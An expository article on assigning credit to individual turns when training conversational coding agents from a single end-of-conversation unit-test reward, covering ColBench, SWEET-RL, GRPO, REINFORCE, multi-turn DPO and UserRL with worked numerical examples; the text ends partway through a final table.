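# Turn-level credit assignment under a single end-of-conversation test reward

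## What is trained, and what does the final test reveal?

Credit assignment means working out which decisions in a sequence caused a result known only at the end. If a chess program loses after forty moves, for example, the loss alone doesn't show which moves were responsible. The problem arises throughout reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards rather than from examples of correct behaviour. It is an old problem, and *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) cites a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky for it.

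Language models that hold conversations face the same problem when training rewards them for how a conversation turns out. For example, a coding assistant, the agent, asks a user questions and then submits a program. Unit tests run the program on chosen inputs, compare its outputs with the expected ones, and return a pass or a fail. This result is the terminal reward, the single score given at the end of the conversation. A trajectory is a whole conversation, from the first request to the submitted code. A turn is one complete message by the agent, followed by the user's reply if the conversation continues.

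Training must use the single terminal reward to change the probability of every message in the conversation. The method that requires the least computation is trajectory-level credit, which applies one number, computed from the terminal reward, to every turn. Turn-level credit gives each turn its own number, so it also needs a way to determine those numbers.

*SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark paper on interactive coding, distinguishes two meanings of "multi-turn" in work on coding agents. In the first, the agent runs commands, edits files and calls tests while the user's request stays fixed. In the second, the user adds information as the work goes on, so only this kind gives the agent a reason to ask questions.

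### A ColBench task

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for the second kind, ColBench (Collaborative Agent Benchmark), alongside a training method that scores each turn using the reference solution. Each backend programming task is based on a Python function of up to 50 lines, the reference code, which the agent never sees. The agent receives the function's signature (its name and argument names) and a high-level description of what it should do. The description leaves out which conditions the function checks and how it treats edge cases. These are the hidden requirements, which the user wants but has not stated.

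The agent's prompt tells it that the problem is highly personalised, that it should ask clarifying questions, and that complicated questions are no use because the user answers in two sentences. A second language model, the user simulator, plays the user. It reads the reference code and replies in ordinary language, without writing any code. The simulator's prompt limits it to facts in the hidden information and requires it to answer that it does not know when asked about anything else. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) reproduces this prompt with an added personality.

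The agent and simulator have at most 10 rounds. When the agent is ready to answer, it starts its message with a fixed phrase announcing an answer, followed by the raw Python. Ten hidden unit tests then run on the submitted function, and the agent receives a reward of 1 or 0, with no score before that. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests a different training method on ColBench, counts a success only when all ten tests pass. It separately reports the fraction of tests passed, which distinguishes a function that fails one test from one that crashes on its first line, since both score zero under the all-or-nothing rule.

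Zhou and colleagues generated the tasks with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They gave it excerpts of web text as inspiration, had it write functions, descriptions and tests, and kept only the functions that passed their own tests. This produced 10,000 training tasks and 1,000 test tasks, and they inspected the test tasks by hand. They also recorded 15,000 conversations for training, with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, not yet trained on the task, as the agent and the 70B model as the user. Training an agent on existing conversations, without having it hold new ones, is called offline learning. The recorded conversations average 1.5 per training task, so there are few second attempts at the same task to compare with the first.

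In this design, the simulator bases its answers on the reference code, and the tests check against the same code. Zhou and colleagues concede that a real collaborator may have only a general idea of the product they want, but they accept the simplification for the sake of reliability. ColBench also has a frontend half, in which the agent drafts web pages, the simulator describes how each draft differs from a reference page, and the terminal reward is an image similarity score between 0 and 1.

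### Three conversations about one function

The appendix to *SWEET-RL* shows three conversations about the same test task. The user wants a function, `recognize_tribe`, that takes `ancestral_data` and `demographic_stats` and decides whether a government should recognize a tribe. The agents are Llama-3.1-8B after SWEET-RL training, the same model without that training, and GPT-4o.

The trained agent first asked what the two arguments contain and which rules apply. The simulator replied that the first is a dictionary and the second a list of dictionaries, and that the rules involve an ancestry ratio and certain documents, but it was not sure of the exact ratio. When the agent asked what kind of ratio this was, the simulator was still unsure of the figure but named three documents: an ancestral certificate, an identity proof and a tribal affiliation. Two more rounds established that all three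 documents are required and that an already recognised tribe should be recognised again, but not what the ratio was. In its last message, the agent drafted a function with a placeholder for the ratio, noticed that the placeholder had no effect, and submitted a version that ignores the ratio, which passed the final test.

The untrained model asked two rounds of questions and got further on the point where the trained model had failed. The simulator told it that at least 25% of the population must have the required ancestry and that the documents form a fixed set of three. Its code used both facts but failed the tests. GPT-4o asked three rounds of questions and also learned the 25% threshold, along with the name of the dictionary key that marks a recognised tribe, but its code failed too.

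Zhou and colleagues present these transcripts as evidence that the trained agent gathers all the information before it answers, while the others jump to conclusions. The trained agent did ask questions for longer, but it submitted its answer without a number that the user had given to both of the other agents. Its pass is therefore poor evidence that its questions had gathered the information it needed.

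The winning function checks for a key named `recognized`, but the simulator's messages to GPT-4o gave the key as probably `recognised_tribe`. The function also searches for the document names among the keys of each dictionary, which the messages described as things like "ancestry" and "documents". If those descriptions match the reference code, the function returns False for practically any input, and it can have passed only because the expected result was False in all ten tests.

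GPT-4o may have scored zero because the simulator gave a misleading answer to a sensible question. GPT-4o asked whether the `demographic_stats` argument contained both the ratio and the documents, and the simulator said yes. GPT-4o's code treats the argument as one dictionary that holds both. But the simulator had described the same argument to the trained model as a list of dictionaries. Given a list, GPT-4o's code would crash for any tribe not already recognised.

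One task is little evidence of how often this happens. When Zhou and colleagues compare models over 1,000 test tasks, accidents of this sort partly average out. In training, though, the calculation uses each conversation's test result, accidents included, and the question is how much that result reveals about any single message.

### The conversation as a decision process

Zhou and colleagues describe the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step while seeing only part of its situation. Each conversation starts with a random draw of an instruction, which the agent sees, and hidden information *c*, which it does not see and which stays the same throughout. In ColBench, *c* is the reference code. At turn *t*, the agent sees the history *h*ₜ, which is everything either side has written so far, and sends a message *a*ₜ.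 The user's reply joins the history, and the next turn begins. Kong and colleagues use a variant for several decision-makers, in which the hidden part is the user's intent.

Taking the whole history as the state removes much of the complication of partial observation. As Pernot and Retault note, this turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything the agent can use. The user's requirements are still hidden, but the agent can reason about how likely different requirements are, and asking the user may reveal them.

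The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over its next message:

π(*a* | *h*) = the probability of sending message *a* after history *h*.

A language model writes a message one token, or word fragment, at a time. The message's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Turn-level credit treats all the tokens in a message as a single decision. *VETTA* (2026), which assigns credit at both the turn and token levels, likewise defines a turn's action as one complete response.

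Write *R* for the terminal reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The value of a history is the expected terminal reward if the current policy carries on from there:

*V*(*h*) = E(*R* | *h*).

With a reward of 0 or 1, this is simply the probability of passing. It averages over everything still open: the agent's later messages, the user's replies, and the hidden requirements that remain possible given what the user has said. Fixing the next message as well gives the action value, *Q*(*h*, *a*) = E(*R* | *h*, *a*). The advantage is the difference between the two:

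*A*(*h*, *a*) = *Q*(*h*, *a*) − *V*(*h*).

A positive advantage means the message gives a better chance of passing than the policy's average message at that point. The advantages at any one point sum to zero when weighted by how often the policy sends each message. Advantage therefore compares the messages available at that point, which is the comparison required for training. A message can have a positive advantage even when the chance of passing is low.

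Most of the training discussed here uses policy-gradient methods, which work directly with such numbers. For each message in a sampled conversation, these methods compute the direction in parameter space that makes that message more likely, written ∇ log π(*a* | *h*). They multiply this direction by the message's credit and add up the results. Positive credit makes a message more likely, and negative credit makes it less likely.

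The raw reward can serve as credit, but it does so poorly. With rewards of 0 and 1, training raises the probability of every message in a passing conversation and never directly lowers the probability of any message. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline *b*, a reference score, and use *R* − *b*. As long as *b* does not depend on the message being judged, the subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible messages sum to one and weighting every message's update by the same amount adds zero on average. A good baseline reduces how much individual updates vary around that average. The value *V*(*h*) is a common choice.

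We cannot compute *V* or *A* exactly for a real conversation, because that would mean averaging over every way it might continue. A critic is a model that estimates them during training and is discarded afterwards. A privileged critic is given information that the agent lacks, such as the reference code.

### A three-turn example with known answers

When a conversation is small enough to list all its outcomes, the true advantages can be calculated directly. The example here is based on a ColBench task in which the user wants a function that finds symmetric objects in a list. Zhou and colleagues single out whether the returned list may contain duplicates as an important question for this task. The example keeps only that question, and its probabilities are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

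The user wants duplicates either kept or removed, each with probability 1/2, but does not say which in the request. In turn 1 the agent asks about duplicates with probability 1/2, and if it asks, the user answers correctly. Otherwise the agent sends a message that does not settle the question. In turn 2 the agent confirms a routine detail, such as the function's name, and what it writes does not affect the outcome. In turn 3 it submits code, which is bug-free with probability 0.8 whether or not it asked about duplicates. The agent follows the user's preference if it knows what the user wants, and otherwise guesses with an even chance of being right. The code passes if it has no bugs and handles duplicates as the user wants.

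The values follow by working backwards from the end. After a question and its answer, only a bug can spoil the result, so the value is 0.8. Without the question the code must be free of bugs and the guess must also be right, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Before turn 1 both courses are equally likely, so the value at the start is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

Asking therefore has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, and not asking has an advantage of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. In turn 2, no message the agent might send changes the chance of passing, which stays at 0.8 or 0.4, so every message has an advantage of 0. Pernot and Retault call a turn like this routine, because the final reward has the same distribution whichever message the policy picks. They grant that exact cases are rare in practice. Their example is a coding agent that has already decided to look into some test failures and now either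 runs the full test suite or reads a cached log, with nearly the same chance of success either way.

The advantage of the code in turn 3 depends on whether the agent asked a question first. If it did, bug-free code is certain to pass, so its advantage is 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, while buggy code has an advantage of 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. If the agent did not ask, it has to guess about duplicates, so bug-free code passes only half the time. Its advantage is then 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1, and that of buggy code is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. Both guesses are equally good given what the agent knows, so choosing one over the other has an advantage of 0.

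All these figures depend on the current policy. Suppose training raises the probability of asking from 0.5 to 0.9. The value at the start rises to 0.76, and the advantage of asking shrinks to +0.04 because the agent now asks most of the time. The advantage of not asking falls to −0.36, so the gap between the two advantages stays at 0.4.

The terminal reward shows none of this directly. Five kinds of conversation can occur:

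| Turn 1 | Code in turn 3 | Probability | Terminal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | No bugs | 0.4 | 1 |
| Asks | Buggy | 0.1 | 0 |
| Does not ask | No bugs, right guess | 0.2 | 1 |
| Does not ask | No bugs, wrong guess | 0.2 | 0 |
| Does not ask | Buggy | 0.1 | 0 |

Out of 100 conversations, 60 pass on average, including 20 in which the agent never asked and guessed right. Of the 40 that fail, 10 contain the good question, followed by a bug. A pass therefore raises the probability that the agent asked from 1/2 to 2/3, and a fail lowers it to 1/4. The test result is evidence about turn 1, but it can mislead. In this example, 30 of the 100 conversations either pass without the question or fail with it.

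The size of the luck can also be calculated. When the agent asks and writes clean code, the three advantages are +0.2, 0 and +0.2. They sum to 0.4, the difference between the reward of 1 and the starting value of 0.6. When the agent makes a lucky guess, the reward is again 0.4 above the starting value, but the advantages are −0.2, 0 and +0.1, which sum to −0.1. The remaining 0.5 comes from the user's wish happening to match the guess, not from any message. When the wish happens not to match, the same clean code loses 0.5.

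Kong and colleagues use the term "honorable failure" for the opposite case, in which the agent draws out the right information and then fails to carry out the task. This is their main objection to training on final outcomes alone. The example favors outcome-based training here, because its user always answers correctly and its tests always check the requirement that the question was about. Neither condition seems to have held in the conversations about `recognize_tribe`.

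Sampling several conversations for the same task helps only if their outcomes differ. Kong and colleagues sampled five per task on ColBench and found that, early in training, all five had the same outcome in 31% of groups with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 35% with Qwen3-4B. Comparing the conversations in such a group cannot rank one above another, let alone rank their individual messages. In the three-turn example, five conversations all have the same outcome only about 9% of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), because the pass rate is close to 50%. A model that still fails most of its tasks will often fail the same task five times in a row, even if it asked some good questions.

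## What happens when every turn gets the same credit?

Trajectory-level credit raises the probability of a lucky guess as much as that of a good question, so it looks too crude to teach an agent when to ask. Averaged over many conversations, however, it changes the probability of each message in the right direction. To see why, write the probability of a whole conversation as the product of the probabilities of the agent's messages and the user's replies. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The user's terms do not depend on the agent's parameters, so they vanish from the gradient, and each conversation contributes

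(*R* − *b*) × [∇ log π(*a*₁ | *h*₁) + … + ∇ log π(*a*ₙ | *h*ₙ)],

where *n* is the number of turns. The average of this expression is the gradient of the expected reward, the direction in which it rises fastest. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), which concerns agents that search for information rather than write code, derives an objective of this form, with one advantage shared by all steps. Trajectory-level methods differ mainly in how they compute the number in front of the bracket.

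### Imitating the conversations that passed

Rejection fine-tuning, the simplest of these methods, discards failed conversations and trains the model to reproduce the agent's messages in the rest. If the conversations come from the current policy, this amounts to using the raw reward as credit, with no baseline.

In the three-turn example, 40 of the 60 passing conversations contain the question about duplicates. A model that imitated them perfectly would ask with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. If the trainers sampled new conversations from this model and repeated the procedure twice, the probability would rise to 4/5 and then 8/9. Each round of training doubles the odds of asking because asking doubles the chance of passing.

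The other 20 passing conversations contain lucky guesses, and the model imitates those too. This does more harm when training returns to the same task several times. If the user in one task wants duplicates removed, every passing conversation without the question contains the guess "remove". The model can learn that answer for that task and skip the question, which won't help it with a new user. This may partly explain why, as Zhou and colleagues observed on ColBench, rejection fine-tuning often led the model to memorize solutions to the training tasks instead of learning a strategy that carried over to new ones.

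### Subtracting a baseline

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, also learns from the failures. With the example's starting value of 0.6 as the baseline, every turn of a passing conversation gets +0.4 and every turn of a failing one gets −0.6. Conversations in which the agent asks pass 80% of the time, so the average credit for asking is

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = +0.2,

which is its true advantage. The average for not asking is −0.2, also correct. But no single conversation ever gives the question a credit of +0.2. The credit is +0.4 or −0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.4, twice the size of the average.

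Averaging this noise away takes a moderate number of conversations. With ten conversations of each kind, the average credit for asking differs from the average for not asking by 0.4, which is twice the standard error of the difference. An exact turn-level advantage would show the same gap in a single pair of conversations. In real training the agent rarely sends the same message twice, so the averaging also depends on the model generalizing across similar questions.

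The routine message in turn 2 gets an average credit of 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. After a question, though, any routine message gets +0.2 on average, because the conversation is already going well. This does no lasting damage, because every message the agent could send at that point gets the same extra amount, which cancels out on average, as a baseline does. It does not cancel in an individual conversation, so training makes the routine message the agent happened to send more or less likely for no good reason. Pernot and Retault, who call this effect signal dilution, prove that the average also cancels for leave-one-out baselines and GRPO.

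For a real task, trainers have to estimate the starting value. A leave-one-out baseline does this by sampling several conversations for the same task and comparing each one with the average of the others. For a group of *G* conversations, the credit for conversation *i* is

*R*ᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (*G* − 1).

*Back to Basics* (2024), which applies the method to language models, compares this baseline to a value function with no parameters to train. Subtracting the average reward of the other conversations leaves the expected gradient unchanged because those conversations are independent of the one being scored. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives a one-line proof.

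### GRPO on four conversations

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also compares conversations on the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems, where the model writes one answer and no user replies. The standard method at the time, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trained a critic alongside the policy. The critic was typically about as large as the policy, which added a substantial memory and computing burden. It was also hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token received a reward. GRPO drops the critic and gives every token in sample *i* the score

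*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a group of four conversations from the three-turn example contains one of each combination of asking and passing. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation:

| Conversation | Reward | GRPO score, every turn | True advantage of turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, passes | 1 | +1 | +0.2 |
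| Asks, fails | 0 | −1 | +0.2 |
| Does not ask, passes | 1 | +1 | −0.2 |
| Does not ask, fails | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |

The two scores for asking sum to zero, and so do the two for not asking. So the agent learns nothing about turn 1 from this group, even though asking doubles its chance of passing.

Only about 6% of groups of four have this make-up. The agent passes more often when it asks than when it doesn't. Over all possible groups of four, GRPO's average score is about +0.32 for asking and −0.32 for not asking, so the agent learns to ask. These averages differ from ±0.2 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

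Without that division, GRPO and leave-one-out are nearly the same method. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), a paper on critics for language models, points out that including a sample's own reward in the mean technically biases the estimate, but only multiplies every score by (*G* − 1)/*G*. In the group of four, leave-one-out gives ±2/3 and GRPO without the division gives ±1/2, three quarters as much.

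Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each group counts. If one of five conversations passes, it scores +2 and the four failures score −0.5 each. If four of the five pass, they score +0.5 each and the failure scores −2. A rare result therefore gets a large positive or negative score, whether it came from a good question or from luck.

The full GRPO objective has two more parts, which limit how far the policy moves. The first takes the ratio of each token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that produced the sample, and removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow range around 1. The second is a penalty for differing from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

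The objective averages over the tokens in each sample. Kong and colleagues keep this averaging when they train on whole conversations, so tokens get equal credit only within the same conversation. A token in a long failed conversation has less weight in the update than a token in a short failed one.

### Groups in which every outcome is the same

If every conversation in a group passes, or every one fails, each reward equals the group mean and all the scores are zero, leaving only the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Leave-one-out baselines have the same problem, but a fixed baseline doesn't. With *b* = 0.6, for example, every turn in a group of failures would still get a score of −0.6.

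For a task with pass rate *p* and a group of *G* independent conversations, the probability that all outcomes agree is

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*.

At a pass rate of 60%, the chance that every conversation in a group gets the same result is 16% for groups of four and 2% for groups of eight. At 14%, close to the success rate of an untrained small model on ColBench, the chance is 47% for groups of five and falls below 10% only with groups of at least 16. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than earlier methods because its scores depend entirely on comparisons within the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. A group that large would take a lot of compute on ColBench, where each sample is a whole conversation.

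Rewarding the fraction of tests passed would produce fewer ties than the all-or-nothing rule. ColBench's reward is all-or-nothing, but Kong and colleagues describe their training reward only as a score for the whole trajectory. Their figures allow a rough check on which kind they used.

Before training, Kong and colleagues' two models solved 14.0% of tasks (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and 15.3% (Qwen3-4B). If every training task had these pass rates and the reward were pass-or-fail, all five attempts in a group would get the same reward in 47% and 44% of groups. Differences in difficulty between tasks would raise these shares. But the shares measured early in training were only 31.3% and 34.5%. Either the reward had more than two levels, as the fraction of tests passed does, or the models were already passing more often when the shares were measured. A pass-or-fail reward would produce the measured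 shares if the models passed about 21% and 19% of the time on every task, so the shares don't show which explanation is right.

Ties are far more common in τ²-bench, which tests models on customer-service dialogues with tool use. Kong and colleagues found ties in 76% and 81% of groups there. The conversations can run to 50 turns, and the untrained models succeed at few of the tasks.

Rewarding the fraction of tests passed also has drawbacks. If four conversations in a group of five pass no tests and the fifth passes one, the fifth scores +2, the same as if it had passed all ten, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. Passing a single test may also be weak evidence that the agent understood the user, as the winning code for `recognize_tribe` suggests.

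Giving no credit to a group of failures is also sometimes correct. If the agent's code would fail whatever the user told it, the value is zero with or without the question, so the question's true advantage is zero. A perfect critic trained on the same reward would give it no credit either. To reward good questions in such conversations, training needs another signal, such as the one Kong and colleagues take from the user's replies.

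### Comparing whole conversations in pairs

REINFORCE and GRPO need new conversations from the current model throughout training. Zhou and colleagues wanted to train on recorded conversations, because collecting new ones with human users would be expensive, so they did not run these methods. They used rejection fine-tuning and multi-turn DPO as baselines.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer a chosen text over a rejected one. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, extended it to models that solve mathematics problems over several rounds with a code interpreter. For each conversation, their method adds up how much more likely the agent's messages have become since the start of training:

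*S* = Σₜ log [π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) / π_ref(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)],

where π_ref is a frozen reference model. The interpreter's messages do not enter the sum. For a winning and a losing conversation on the same problem, the loss is

−log σ(η [*S*(winner) − *S*(loser)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and η is a constant. Each training step makes all the agent's messages in the winner more likely and all those in the loser less likely, with the same weight on every turn. The weight shrinks as the model comes to favor the winner. Within one pair, then, multi-turn DPO is also a form of trajectory-level credit.

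In the three-turn example, suppose we pair a random passing conversation with a random failing one. In 6 out of 12 pairs, only the passing conversation contains the question, so training makes asking more likely. In 1 out of 12, only the failing one contains it, so training makes asking less likely. Correct comparisons therefore outnumber misleading ones by six to one. In the remaining 5 out of 12, turn 1 is the same in both conversations, so its effects cancel.

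Xiong and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics. With a fine-tuned Gemma-1.1-it-7B, a small open Google model, accuracy on the GSM8K benchmark rose by 6.4 points to 83.9%. On MATH, which is harder, it rose by 5.1 points to 51.2%.

Xiong and colleagues' derivation assumes that the model's output determines the reply it gets, which is true of a code interpreter but not of a user. The derivation splits the reward of a conversation into three parts: η*S* for the best policy, a constant that is the same for both conversations, and a sum of surprises. A surprise is the difference between the value after a reply and the value expected before it. An interpreter's output follows from the code, so the surprises are zero. Xiong and colleagues state that when a human or another language model writes the replies, the loss becomes biased and no longer leads to the best policy.

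ColBench is such a case, and the simulator's answers about the ratio in `recognize_tribe` differed between conversations. These differences can come from chance as well as from the wording of the question, but multi-turn DPO credits them to the agent's messages. Xiong and colleagues suggest training a value model to estimate the effect of chance and correct for it, but that would bring back the critic that DPO avoids. Even with the bias from chance, Zhou and colleagues found that multi-turn DPO beat rejection fine-tuning on ColBench.

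### Ways to spread rewards over a conversation

A trainer can keep GRPO's comparisons within a group and still use a simple rule to vary the credit from turn to turn. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several such rules in *UserRL*. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on conversations with a simulated user, sampling eight conversations per task. The tasks included travel planning, persuasion and guessing games, but no collaborative coding. Rewards also came during the conversation, whereas ColBench gives one only at the end.

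Qian and colleagues made two separate choices. The first was how to score the whole conversation: either as the plain sum of its rewards, or as a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less. The mean and standard deviation of these scores served to normalize the credit within each group. The second was how to divide credit among the turns:

- The naive rule gives each turn only the reward it earned immediately.
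- The equalized rule gives every turn in the conversation the same amount, as in GRPO.
- Reward-to-go gives each turn the discounted sum of its own reward and all later ones.
- Exponential mapping rescales each turn's immediate reward to between 0.5 and 1.

The naive rule led to a quick collapse in training, which Qian and colleagues attribute to the many turns with no reward, including useful clarifying questions. They left it out of the main comparison. The other combinations had these average scores over eight environments:

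| Credit for each turn | Score of the conversation | 8B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized | Discounted sum | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Reward-to-go | Discounted sum | 0.554 | 0.490 |
| Exponential mapping | Discounted sum | 0.534 | 0.515 |
| Equalized | Plain sum | 0.508 | 0.466 |

Equal credit did best in both models when the conversation's score was discounted. Switching from the plain to the discounted sum raised the average by about 0.06, more than any difference between the rules for individual turns. The average counts every test task equally, and 471 of the 1,010 tasks are travel planning, so it reflects the smaller environments less.

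When the only reward comes at the end, the naive rule gives every message before the code a raw reward of zero. In the group of four conversations above, Qian and colleagues' formula turns this into (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1 for turn 1, regardless of whether the agent asked a question or passed the test. Reward-to-go with a discount of 0.9 per turn gives the code in a passing three-turn conversation a raw credit of 1 and the opening question 0.81. In the example, however, the question and the bug-free code that follows it have the same true advantage.

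If the conversation's score is multiplied by 0.9 for each extra turn, a question that raises the chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.8 is still worth asking, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, but one that raises it from 0.75 to 0.8 is not, because 0.72 is less than 0.75. Discounting also breaks ties among passing conversations of different lengths, but it doesn't help when every conversation in a group fails.

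Equal credit can produce large gains in collaborative coding. Kong and colleagues later used the best UserRL combination, equalized credit with a discounted score, as a baseline on ColBench. It raised the share of tasks solved from 14.0% to 32.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 15.3% to 34.2% for Qwen3-4B.

Qian and colleagues' comparison is evidence against exponential mapping and reward-to-go, neither of which uses what a message says to assign credit. Exponential mapping gives an insightful question and an irrelevant one the same credit if neither earns an immediate reward. Reward-to-go favors turns close to a reward, even when the decisive progress came earlier. Qian and colleagues do not conclude that all turns matter equally, and their comparison leaves open whether a model that reads the messages could assign credit better.

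## How does SWEET-RL score each turn using the hidden requirements?

SWEET-RL uses a critic to score each message individually against the reference code. Stage 1 trains the critic on test results for whole conversations, since no labels are available for single messages. In stage 2, the critic ranks alternative messages for the same point in a conversation, and the agent learns to prefer the higher-ranked ones. The agent never receives the reference code, so after training it can work with users whose requirements nobody has written down.

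### Stage 1: training a critic on pairs of conversations

Each training example consists of two recorded conversations about the same task, one with a higher terminal reward than the other. The critic gives every agent message a score, *s*, and a conversation's total is the sum of its scores. Zhou and colleagues link these totals to the test results with the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two totals into the probability that the first conversation is the better one. Equal totals give a probability of 1/2, and a large lead gives a probability close to 1. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct order,

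−log σ(β [Σₜ *s*(*h*ₜ⁺, *a*ₜ⁺, *c*) − Σₜ *s*(*h*ₜ⁻, *a*ₜ⁻, *c*)]),

where + marks the better conversation, − marks the worse one, *c* is the reference code, and β is a constant (0.1 in the published training script).

Each score comes from comparing two language models that start as copies of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training changes one and leaves the other frozen. Both receive the reference code and the conversation so far. For a message made up of *L* tokens, *w*₁ to *w*_L, the score is

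*s*(*h*, *a*, *c*) = (1/*L*) Σₗ log [π_θ(*w*ₗ | *h*, *w*₁…*w*ₗ₋₁, *c*) / π_ref(*w*ₗ | *h*, *w*₁…*w*ₗ₋₁, *c*)],

where π_θ is the trained model and π_ref the frozen one. A token that training has made twice as likely contributes log 2, about 0.69, before the division by *L*, and one that it has made half as likely contributes −0.69. Before training, the two models are identical and every score is zero.

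The formula uses only the history, the message and the reference code, so the critic can score messages that no user has answered, as it must in stage 2. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes the critic as also receiving the complete future trajectory, but the formula does not include it.

The loss has almost the same form as that of multi-turn DPO, but multi-turn DPO trains the agent itself. Showing the agent the reference code would teach it to rely on something it won't have later. SWEET-RL trains a separate model on the pairs, so that model can use the code.

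The other difference is the division by message length. Suppose training has raised the probability of every token by 1%. Without the division, a question of 20 tokens would score about 0.2 and a program of 300 tokens about 3, so the program would dominate the total because it is longer. Dividing by length gives both a score of about 0.01. Stage 2 would have the same problem without the division, because the candidates for one turn differ in length. A drawback is that a decisive question within a long message counts for less, because the other tokens dilute its effect on the average. The published script enables this averaging for the critic but not for the agent.

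Stage 1 has few pairs to learn from, because each pair requires two conversations on the same task with different rewards. The 15,000 recordings can include two conversations for at most 7,500 of the 10,000 tasks, and for many of those tasks both conversations will have earned the same reward.

### Stage 2: ranking messages the agent might have sent

Stage 2 returns to the recorded conversations and stops at each of the agent's turns. The agent reads the history up to that point and writes 16 candidate messages. The critic scores each one with the reference code in view and ranks them. The procedure then draws one message at random from the top eight, as the chosen one, and one from the bottom eight, as the rejected one. The agent trains on this pair with the standard DPO loss,

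−log σ(β [log (π(*a*⁺ | *h*) / π_ref(*a*⁺ | *h*)) − log (π(*a*⁻ | *h*) / π_ref(*a*⁻ | *h*))]).

Here π is the agent, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this training, and *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ are the chosen and rejected messages. The reference code *c* does not appear in the formula and affects the agent only through the critic's choice of which message is *a*⁺ and which is *a*⁻.

In the paper, Zhou and colleagues write this loss with a ratio of logarithms, log π / log π_ref, instead of the logarithm of a ratio, log(π / π_ref). This must be a mistake, because the printed version would train the agent in the wrong direction. Suppose the frozen model gives the chosen message a log-probability of −50 and the agent raises it to −49. The logarithm of the ratio rises from 0 to 1, as it should, but the ratio of the logarithms falls from 1 to 0.98. The published code is adapted from a standard DPO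 training program.

Stage 2 sends no candidates to the user simulator and runs no tests. Its main computational work is writing and scoring up to 160 messages for a ten-turn conversation. The example script reduces this work by sampling candidates for only a tenth of the data and drawing four random pairs from the rankings. The DPO loss depends only on how likely the chosen message is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even while both become less likely. To counter this, the script adds a term, with a weight of 0.01, that directly raises the probability of the chosen message.

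The chosen and rejected messages follow the same history, so comparing them is much less noisy than comparing whole conversations. In turn 1 of the three-turn example, about half of the 16 candidates would ask about duplicates. A critic that scored the question correctly would put those candidates in the top half, and every pair would teach the agent to ask. If only two of the 16 asked, the chosen message would ask in a quarter of the pairs. In the other pairs, neither message would ask, and the ranking would reflect small errors in the critic.

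Ranking also discards the size of the differences. In turn 2, where every message has the same chance of leading to a pass, the 16 candidates are still split into a top half and a bottom half. Random errors in this ranking tend to cancel over many tasks, but a consistent error, such as a preference for a certain style, would train the agent to adopt that style without improving its chance of passing.

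### What do the advantages in one conversation add up to?

Zhou and colleagues call the critic's score an advantage. To justify training it on whole conversations, they give a lemma (Lemma B.1 in their appendix) whose proof states that a conversation's advantages add up to its reward. The correct sum is the reward minus the starting value. To see why, suppose the agent's message and the reference code together determine the user's reply. The action value of a message is then the value of the history that follows it, so

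*A*(*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *c*) = *V*(*h*ₜ₊₁, *c*) − *V*(*h*ₜ, *c*),

except in the last turn, where the terminal reward *R* takes the place of the next value. Adding up three turns gives

[*V*(*h*₂, *c*) − *V*(*h*₁, *c*)] + [*V*(*h*₃, *c*) − *V*(*h*₂, *c*)] + [*R* − *V*(*h*₃, *c*)] = *R* − *V*(*h*₁, *c*).

Every value in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the reward and the starting value remain.

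In the three-turn example, the critic receives *c*, which specifies whether the user wants duplicates kept or removed, so it can score a right guess above a wrong one. If the agent has not asked, its chance of passing before it writes the code is 0.4, so bug-free code with the right guess has an advantage of 1 − 0.4 = +0.6. Without access to *c*, the same code had an advantage of +0.1, and the other 0.5 counted as luck.

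| Conversation | Reward | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, no bugs | 1 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Asks, buggy | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Does not ask, no bugs, right guess | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
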